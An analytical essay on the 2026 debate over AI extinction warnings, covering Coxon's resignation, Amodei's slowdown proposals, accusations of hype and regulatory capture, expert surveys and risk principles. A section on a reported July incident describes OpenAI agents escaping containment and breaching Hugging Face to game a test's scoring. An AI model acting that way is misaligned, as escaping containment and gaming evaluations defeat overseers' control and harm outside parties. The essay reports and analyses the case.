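Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Coxon had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, only about four months of it at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

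Several colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that the company's staff sincerely believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. A Pentagon official dismissed the discussion as a "doom loop".

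On 12 September Amodei published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on safety has time to catch up. Two developments had changed his mind. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

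- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China.

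Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day and that Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Trump rejected the plan, saying it might make America lose its lead over China.

Amodei expected suspicion, noting in the essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them. Critics repeated all three accusations within days.

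### The charge that the warnings were a sales pitch

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made the most careful version of the advertising claim. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) quoted Coxon's insistence that his post was not a marketing stunt, and did not accuse him of lying. He wrote that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that it works as advertising "intentional or not". He argued that AI is enormously expensive and its business model unproven, so companies need people to believe that the technology is powerful enough to justify the spending, and the most impressive proof of power anyone could offer is that it might cause extinction.

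Richard Seymour made a harsher argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He wrote that insiders who talk of wiping out humanity mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. He also repeated the older complaint that the fantasy distracts from damage AI is already doing. Goble's *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (2026) quotes the investor Michael Burry calling the warnings "hype and puffery".

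Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, wrote in GZERO Media that the leaders of AI companies were exaggerating, some strategically and others without realising it. He found the argument that AI could cause extinction vague, and noted that Coxon, when pressed for details by an interviewer, mentioned a new virus or an attack on critical infrastructure. Bremmer called these "crisis risks", which could kill people without ending civilisation. He also saw two commercial motives, saying that companies want excitement before they sell shares and would welcome a slowdown because they are struggling to finance and build enough data centres.

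Bremmer did not think the exaggeration would lead to excessive rules. He complained that governments were doing too little and wanted an independent international body to govern AI, much as central banks guard the financial system. His position shows that a person can think the companies overstate the danger as advertising and still want them under tighter control.

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had barely questioned Coxon and Hubinger because they assumed that people who make a technology must understand it best. He thought the industry had spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He also quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and wrote that people who design regulations around "a future fantasy" give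 up on governing the technology in front of them.

Some evidence from the financial markets supports the critics. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts whether the warnings troubled investors, and Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P answered "No". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger, if anything, helped the companies, because businesses and governments that once had a choice about buying AI would now need it to defend themselves.

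Other investors told Peck that the talk could backfire. Paul Kedrosky said a frightened White House might take a stake in an AI company and dilute its other shareholders' holdings. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Adam Kinzinger, a former US congressman, argued that the talk had already backfired, attributing much of the public anger at data centres to the industry having spent two years telling people to be afraid.

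Buyers pushed Anthropic's shares 17 percent above the offer price when trading began on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The warnings clearly did not drive buyers away. It is unclear whether they attracted any, because the company's fast-growing revenue gave investors an ordinary reason to buy. Kedrosky suggested in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that fear was part of the appeal. He compared the shares to the last plane out of Saigon, a final chance to make money before something worse happened. He was half joking, and nobody has published a survey of the buyers.

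Serazio's own research does not fit well with the idea that AI companies are deliberately campaigning to spread alarm. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and the themes he names include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If companies thought that warnings of extinction would sell chatbots to households, they would presumably put them in their commercials. The warnings may still impress investors without appearing there.

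凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises in Chinese a programme in which TechCrunch's editors discussed whether the summer's incidents served as publicity. Kirsten Korosec thought that companies which keep disclosing their models' bad behaviour might be showing off without meaning to. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent cases did not look like polished promotion, and that they made the companies look as though they did not fully control their products.

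### The charge of regulatory capture

On 15 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told a House committee that large laboratories must not achieve regulatory capture, "because that will stop innovation", and called for more American open-source models. Channel 4 News reported that he and JD Vance, the vice-president, saw the slowdown as a cynical plot to squash smaller AI companies. Its writer thought they might have a point, but said people should listen when an industry's leaders plead for restraint.

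In the same hearing, Bessent accused the laboratories of wanting an exemption from liability, which is part of the deflection claim. He did not contradict himself, since a firm could want both a barrier against its rivals and immunity for itself. But the waiver he seems to have had in mind was much narrower. FedScoop notes that Amodei had asked for a waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Such a waiver is a matter of competition law and would not protect anyone from a lawsuit over harm. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is better evidence for Bessent's charge.

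A week later, Bessent repeated that the government would not act as a liability shield, Pringle reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). By early October, he was criticising "alarmism" about AI while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

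David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, attacked the plan on 18 September. Townhall's column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Amodei had named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. Sacks denied that it was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

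The suspicion of a cartel has a simple economic basis. A company that fears its rivals must keep buying chips and training new models, whatever the cost. If all the leading companies agree to slow down, each can spend less and still keep its place. *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (Dayen, 2026) similarly argues from the political left that a slower pace is in the frontier developers' financial interest. Amodei acknowledged the legal problem when he wrote that, for antitrust reasons, the government should mediate or enable the discussions. Townhall's columnist treats this as a confession, but a company that wanted to stay within the law would also ask the government to take part.

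Townhall's columnist also explains how a safety rule could favour large firms. An audit costs roughly the same for a rich company as for a poor one, so a large firm can easily afford it, but a start-up may not survive the expense. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does. He notes that Amodei proposes audits in his essay but does not mention product liability.

The argument is sound for a rule that applies to everyone. It is weaker if lawmakers exempt small models, because a start-up would not have to pay for an audit until it built a larger one. The column also names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but Meta made over $60 billion in profit the year before and could afford audits. It would have more trouble with rules that depend on a developer being able to monitor or withdraw its model, which Meta cannot do once people have downloaded a copy.

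### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, answered the critics on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He lists the accusations of hype, distraction and regulatory capture and calls them all "clearly false". He leaves out the over-regulation claim, and his reply does not depend on it. Castro, who blamed governments and non-profit organisations for the alarm, could accept every fact that Alexander cites.

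Alexander first cites experts who have no company to promote, including the mostly academic AI researchers who answered a survey, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who began warning the public in 2023. He also cites people who were willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. LeCun, the best-known sceptic of comparable standing to Hinton and Bengio, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so commercial interest does not distinguish people who are worried about AI from people who are not.

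This refutes the idea that companies invented the danger to sell their products. It also weakens any version of the deflection or barrier claim in which the fear exists only because firms spread it. Critics still have two replies. The first, in the Townhall column, traces money from early investors in Anthropic to groups that promoted Coxon's post, and notes that Coxon had once held a scholarship from the foundation of one of those investors, Dustin Moskovitz. Such links matter when someone presents an advocacy group as independent, but they do not apply to Hinton or hundreds of academics at conferences. The second is Ball's doubt that AI researchers are the right people to ask, which is harder to answer with a survey of AI researchers.

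Alexander next shows that Amodei held his views long before he had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of them. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped companies would cooperate on safety as AI grew more powerful. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

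The record is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere. It is also some evidence against the barrier claim, because he favoured cooperation between laboratories years before Anthropic existed and could profit from it. But it does not explain why he called for a slower pace in September 2026, shortly before his company sold shares. He had believed in the danger for 13 years without making that call. He says the technology had changed over the summer. Critics can object to his position without deciding whether that is the whole explanation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that the concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race.

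Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The data-centre protests and Kedrosky's point about the White House give him some support. A company that wanted only to impress investors could boast of its revenue without warning voters that its technology might kill them. But the successful share sale suggests that the damage to Anthropic was bearable, and people sometimes adopt foolish strategies. More importantly, his argument rebuts only the claim that there was a deliberate plan, which Serazio and Ball do not make. An executive who sincerely believes his warnings can still benefit from them and prefer the rules that suit his company.

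Whether safety rules would shut out smaller firms depends on what the rules cost, which Alexander has tried to estimate elsewhere. In an exchange published by Strange Loop Canon, he estimates that safety testing might add a thousandth to the cost of training a model. People in AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the figure to about 1 percent. The blog's author replies that this holds only if a company can keep testing separate from its other work, and that no organisation can, because teams would have to coordinate with the evaluators and everyone would work more slowly. Both were arguing about whether safety rules would make America fall behind China, so neither figure is an estimate of what a start-up would pay. If testing cost every company the same amount, 1 percent of a giant's training budget could exceed a small company's entire budget.

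### The dispute after Anthropic's share sale

By November some people who took the danger most seriously had adopted the barrier claim. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed what they called the "misanthropic statement" just before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), they accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its own safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The signatories included Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute behind the 2023 pause letter. Tegmark claimed that Anthropic's leaders speak of extinction in public and boast privately to investors about their lead in self-improving AI. These signatories believe the warning but distrust the company giving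 it, and Alexander's reply does not address that position.

Critics on the right reached the same conclusion about the company from the opposite premise. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, called the warnings "sci-fi" and argued that Anthropic, which keeps its models closed and expensive, gains when people distrust open ones. He added that a communications firm had sought interviews for Coxon, which he took as a sign that the resignation was less spontaneous than it looked. But many people who suddenly become famous accept help with the press, and the firm's involvement does not show that Anthropic arranged anything.

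On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he asks Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and safety conditions that companies must meet before advancing further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block models it judged unsafe, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic said it had already postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

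The essay makes the deflection claim harder to apply to Anthropic, because Amodei now wants binding duties on his own company, including on the models it uses internally. In September he had relied more on voluntary agreement, and at the end of that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The delay was a real disadvantage in a race where, by his account, leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But he chose that disadvantage and could limit it, and the delay also postponed an expensive training run.

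The essay gave critics something more definite to examine on the claim that rules create a barrier to competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also asked who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. A rule confined to frontier models might never apply to his own company. Firms just below the frontier, which hope to catch up, are the most likely to face this barrier.

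Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, objected that the same proposals were too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states would build the technology first and that companies can build it safely. A permanent ban would cost Anthropic far more than audits or a 90-day wait, and it would give the company no advantage over a start-up, because neither could build the product.

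## The argument that leaders must warn of catastrophe

Defenders of the summits can admit that AI companies profit from fear and that too few campaigners were let into the Bletchley summit, and still think Rishi Sunak was right to speak about extinction. They have four independent reasons for this view.

The simplest argument is that leaders owe the public candour, because people who would bear a risk are entitled to hear about it, especially when those creating it already discuss it among themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he complained that his former employers were playing down the power of what they were building. The non-profit Palisade Research then published interviews with 12 current and former staff of the leading laboratories, summarised in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva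 existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, a figure he finds absurdly high.

A prime minister who had heard such estimates and spoke only about economic growth would be withholding information from voters. But to be candid, he should also pass on the doubts, as Sunak did. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample, and other experts think the danger is close to zero.

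Defenders also argue, as Sunak did, that a large enough loss deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Philosophers have examined this reason more carefully than the other three.

Another reason for leaders to warn of catastrophe is that a new danger has no officials whose job is to deal with it until politicians decide to pay for some. Aviation already has accident investigators, and medicine has drug regulators. Ciaran Martin, the Oxford professor who thought Bletchley better than nothing, used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he wrote that deadlines matter in bureaucracies because officials have to produce something to meet them. He counted it as an achievement that a working international policy community now existed and had dates for its next meetings, even though he called the existential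 threat "probably remote".

Finally, precautions are easier to take before a technology is entrenched. Martin's example is the internet, which engineers designed "without security in mind". Vinton Cerf, who co-wrote one of its basic protocols, has said that he and his colleagues did not foresee people deliberately using the network to do harm. By the time the harm was obvious, too much depended on the original design to replace it, and the public now suffers daily cyber-attacks as a result. Martin hoped that Bletchley would help governments avoid repeating the mistake with AI.

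The internet also shows a difficulty with acting early. If Cerf's colleagues could not foresee the abuse, a safety law written in the 1970s might well have guarded against the wrong things. Sunak gave a similar reason for not rushing to regulate AI. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for research, testing and rules that officials can revise than for a detailed statute.

### "Big bang, low bar"

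Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thought that public debate about AI kept ignoring an elementary rule of safety. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) says that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for the rule as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that people who broke it would be told so. His main target was the 2023 Nature editorial, whose dismissal of the warnings he called "little short of reckless". He argued that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to rule the warnings out, though he did not claim that the warnings were correct.

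Price borrows from another philosopher, Heather Douglas, the idea that how much proof anyone should demand depends on which error would do more damage. Hospital emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack victims because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price concludes that people who want to set extinction aside, even experts, need a far stronger case than those who want someone to look into it.

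His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued for hours the day before that the weather was too cold to launch safely. NASA officials said they were appalled by this advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official inquiry, found that the agency's engineers estimated the risk at closer to 1 in 100.

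Price thinks a technology that might threaten the whole species should meet a much higher safety standard than a shuttle, and he uses commercial aviation for comparison. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or around one for every 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from such an AI.

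The airline comparison is crude because the airline figure is a risk per flight, and nobody has settled what AI's equivalent of a flight would be. It might be the release of one model, a year of development or the whole history of the technology, and the acceptable number would differ in each case. The shuttle is closer to AI in one respect, since there had been too few launches to calculate reliable odds and NASA had to rely on its engineers' judgement. Price uses this to answer people who object that probabilities for AI are not objective. But researchers who warn of extinction cannot be nearly as specific as Thiokol's engineers, who could name the part that would fail and the weather that would make it fail. Price grants that expertise was exceptionally clear-cut in the Challenger case.

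### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the principle can justify. Suppose a government is considering a precaution against AI, such as a testing programme, with money that would save 1,000 lives if spent elsewhere. The programme would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 1 percent of its current level.

If the present chance is *p*, the programme saves an expected *p* × 0.01 × 8 billion lives, or 80 million × *p*. This is more than 1,000 lives if *p* is greater than 1 in 80,000. An opponent whose only objection is that the catastrophe is unlikely would have to be more than 99.998 percent sure that it will not happen. Few people can claim to be that sure about a technology that changes every few months.

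The 1 percent was a guess, however, and the answer depends on it as much as on *p*. If the programme cuts the risk by only 0.01 percent, it is worth its cost when *p* exceeds 1 in 800. If it cuts the risk by one part in a million, *p* has to exceed 1 in 8. A programme that achieves nothing is a waste at any probability, and one that lets a more reckless developer take the lead could do harm even if it were free.

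Enormous stakes are a reason to look for good precautions, but they do not show that a particular proposal is the best use of the money. Suppose spending the same sum on pandemic preparation would save an expected 10,000 people. The AI programme is then the better choice only if *p* exceeds 1 in 8,000. And if a rival AI programme would cut the same risk by 2 percent for the same price, the government should prefer the rival whatever *p* is.

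The American judge Richard Posner did a cost-benefit analysis of a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009) criticizes it. Posner put the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He valued the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion and put its probability at one in a million over ten years, which adds an expected loss of $500 million and gives the collider a net loss of $100 million. His figure for extinction assumed that a human life was worth $50,000. *The Black Hole Case* suggests $35,000 as an equally defensible guess, and that change alone would turn the net loss into a gain of about $50 million.

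The sums are far larger for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model to estimate that a well-meaning planner would pay at least 10 percent of everything people consume each year to eliminate the danger, even if the chance of doom were around 1 percent. But the model compares a risky AI with one that is certain to be safe, so it makes the same assumption about effectiveness in its most generous form, that the money removes the danger completely.

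### Pascal's mugging and the experts' estimates

Price considers an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You do not believe him, but he can keep raising the sum until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to outweigh what is in the wallet. Similarly, if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone could rule out any action by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome.

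Price calls this a reasonable point and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He then argues that the objection does not apply to AI, because AI experts give probabilities that are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer if the estimates are meaningful, so its strength depends heavily on the surveys that produced them.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. In one question, AI Impacts asked for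 the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

In the 2023 round of the survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 percent of the researchers thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad result at 5 percent or more.

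Critics of the 2023 AI Impacts survey objected to its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, said he declined to take part because many questions assumed a doomer's perspective. For some questions, respondents had to suppose that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because nobody had specified how AI would kill everyone. The magazine also noted that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that researchers should be asked in at least one survey whether they think the risk is real.

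The wording of a question can change the answers. In the latest round, respondents expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. The two events sound similar, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. People whose forecasts shift that much with the wording probably have no firm probability of extinction in mind either.

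It is harder to tell which way the errors run. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Defenders can argue that learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, while critics can answer that only people who are already concerned study it.

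*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey by researchers at University College London, appears at first to refute this argument. It analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in the summer of 2024 to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. More people named malicious use, misinformation or lost jobs, and no single worry reached 11 percent. Jack Stilgoe, one of the team, has elsewhere criticised the focus on extinction, and the team considers the framing of the AI Impacts survey badly flawed.

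The results are compatible because AI Impacts asked how likely the worst outcome was, while the London team asked which single thing worried people most. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about deepfakes. Similarly, 83 percent of AI Impacts' respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Still, one might expect someone who sincerely believed in a one-in-ten chance of extinction to mention it first. That so few did suggests that many researchers hold their estimates without much conviction.

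Price's argument doesn't need precise estimates. If the median respondent had overestimated the danger by a factor of 8,000, the true figure would still be about 1 in 80,000, the threshold in the invented example. Forecasters in a separate tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent, which is well below the AI Impacts figure but far above the odds in Pascal's mugging. The uncertainty matters much more to a leader who wants to quote a number to the public.

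*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to compare AI's dangers with each other, surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts estimated at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 18 risks, including a 21.5 percent chance from AI with dangerous capabilities. "Catastrophic" harm included more than a million deaths, but also any damage above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. The team warns that the percentages record beliefs, not measured frequencies.

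The experts did not agree on what to worry about. When each chose three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyber-attacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of the lists. Concentration of power and disinformation came next. A politician would misreport the experts by saying either that they rank extinction above everything else or that they regard catastrophe as a fantasy.

The same study also covers how well precautions might work, which was the weak point of the invented example. The experts imagined a future in which governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. They put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities in that future at 12 percent, a little over half the earlier figure. If they are right, precautions could cut the risk by far more than 1 percent. However, they were judging disasters less severe than extinction, and Saeri and colleagues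 described the precautions only vaguely, so each expert may have pictured a different set.

### The Hugging Face incident

Since the summer of 2026, people who warn of catastrophe have been able to cite an event as well as estimates. During a test that July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Outside investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could beat it.

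Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations to warn about AI, told NPR that the agents clearly understood they were solving the task in a way nobody intended and "just did not seem to care". NPR's Geoff Brumfiel linked this to an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips ends up destroying whatever gets in its way (*What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*). In September Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

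Sceptics saw the breach as an engineering failure. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would bet money that the companies could prevent every such case in future. A columnist for the Irish site TechCentral.ie called the breach "extremely bad", but blamed the poor information security that is routine across industry. In his view, a language model has no mind and cannot decide to wipe anyone out, so people should examine what is done with it.

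The incident is good evidence for the limited claim that a leading company can lose control of its own systems. One did for a time, and the systems did something their makers had not asked for and would have forbidden. Whether the systems have minds makes little difference to the firm they attacked. But nothing in the episode came close to killing anyone, and Huang may be right that better containment would have stopped it. He also sells the chips these systems run on, and he is predicting what companies will manage to do later. Defenders of the summits can reply that companies had still not managed it by July 2026, nearly three years after Bletchley.

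### False alarms

Warnings that come to nothing can do harm. Martin, who admired the Bletchley summit, also gave the best-informed version of this objection. A decade or two earlier, governments had warned of a "Cyber 9/11" or a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", in good faith "but quite wrongly". He wrote that officials concentrated on a threat that turned out to be almost non-existent, and paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data on an industrial scale. He summarised the lesson as "Hype hurts security". Martin drew on long experience but offered no measurements. Still, his example is awkward for those who defend warnings of catastrophe, because the clearest case of a false alarm concerns the internet, which is also their favourite example of the need to act early.

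Price's principle makes false alarms inevitable. If a government took ten unrelated dangers seriously, each with a 1 percent chance of happening, then about nine times in ten none of them would happen. That would not show that the government had been foolish, just as a diagnosis of indigestion does not show that an emergency room was wrong to examine a patient with chest pain. But the public sees only that nothing happened. It cannot easily tell whether the precaution was sensible but turned out not to be needed, was a response to a baseless scare, or averted the danger.

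If people stop listening, the next warning may fail when it matters. That loss counts against issuing a warning, and it grows with how confidently the speaker made the claim. Strictly, the "could" in Coxon's post commits him to very little, but many readers will remember his date, the end of the decade, and will be able to check it in 2030. Sunak's phrase "most unlikely but extreme" will stay credible for longer, because it would lead people to expect years without a catastrophe.

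### Preparing people and frightening them

Thiokol's engineers wrote to their managers six months before the launch, and on the last day they argued with the people who could postpone it. They did not go on television. Under Price's rule, NASA should have listened, but the rule doesn't cover how much to tell the public, or in what tone. Airlines prepare constantly for crashes, and cabin crew explain the emergency exits calmly.

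Defenders can answer that the engineers' discretion failed and seven people died. They can add that the shuttle programme had a committee to appeal to. AI had none in 2023, and Price argues that where institutions are missing, responsibility falls on anyone able to influence the discussion. He meant bodies such as national academies and scientific journals, which he wanted to "stand back from the noise", so he was asking for better judgement more than for louder warnings.

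Unlike the engineers, Sunak could act himself. He could set up a British institute for testing models without frightening anyone. But he needed other governments to come to Bletchley, and they would have wanted to know why. Whether he also had to mention pandemics and nuclear war depends partly on whether fear moves people to act, which has to be tested by experiment and can't be settled by a principle of risk management. Martin thought Sunak's message faltered here, and was amused by a newspaper headline in which Sunak told people not to be alarmist while likening AI to nuclear war. He thought Kamala Harris handled the same tension a little more deftly.

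Candour limits what a leader can leave out, though it does not determine the tone of a warning. A leader who quotes the AI Impacts median of 10 percent to argue for slowing down should also report that the same researchers were divided on pace. Asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose slower and 34 percent chose faster. They agreed much more about AI safety research, which 72 percent wanted to increase.

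## Whether AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war

The sentence that Rishi Sunak quoted puts AI in the company of dangers that almost everyone takes seriously. People who repeat the comparison do not all mean the same thing by it. They may be making any of these claims:

- Equal probability: a catastrophe caused by AI is as likely as a pandemic or a nuclear war.
- Equal scale: at its worst, AI could do as much damage as either.
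- Equal priority: governments should work as hard to prevent it.
- The same remedy: governments should control AI as they control nuclear weapons, with treaties, inspectors and state control of the key materials.

The extinction statement says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." It is unclear how high a priority this is, because "alongside" can mean equal to those risks or merely on the same list. The statement also assumes that AI poses some risk of extinction, and the word "other" puts that risk in the same broad class as pandemics and nuclear war.

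A risk's priority depends on its probability and scale. As with the invented testing programme, it also depends on how much prevention could achieve and how much others are already doing.

Ordinary people and experts both distinguish how likely a risk is from how much damage it would do when asked about each separately. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from AI. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. The expert sample is weak because only 120 of the 8,000 researchers contacted took part, but the voters' answers show the same pattern.

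### From "priority" to "scale"

People began to replace "priority" with "scale" almost at once, starting with the headline on the organisers' press release. A week later, the Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) stayed closer to the original wording, reporting that the signatories wanted the risks treated with "the same urgency" as pandemics or nuclear war. But that month Sunak, about to meet President Biden, told reporters that AI's creators had talked of "risks on a scale on parallel with nuclear war and pandemics", according to The Independent. Specialists made the same substitution, including Afina and Lewis (2023), who wrote in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, that some industry leaders and scientists had called AI "as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war".

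When Sunak quoted the statement exactly in October, The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) overstated it in the headline but reported it accurately in the opening sentence. LBC kept the word "priority" in its headline.

As Sunak arrived for the second day of the Bletchley summit on 2 November, someone asked him whether a Terminator-style rise of the machines was possible. Radio NewsHub's *Rishi Sunak says we cant be certain about the risks of AI* (2023) reports that he said people in the industry disagreed, that "we can't be certain" and that it was important not to be alarmist. He then said there was "a case to believe" that AI "may pose a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", so leaders had a responsibility to act.

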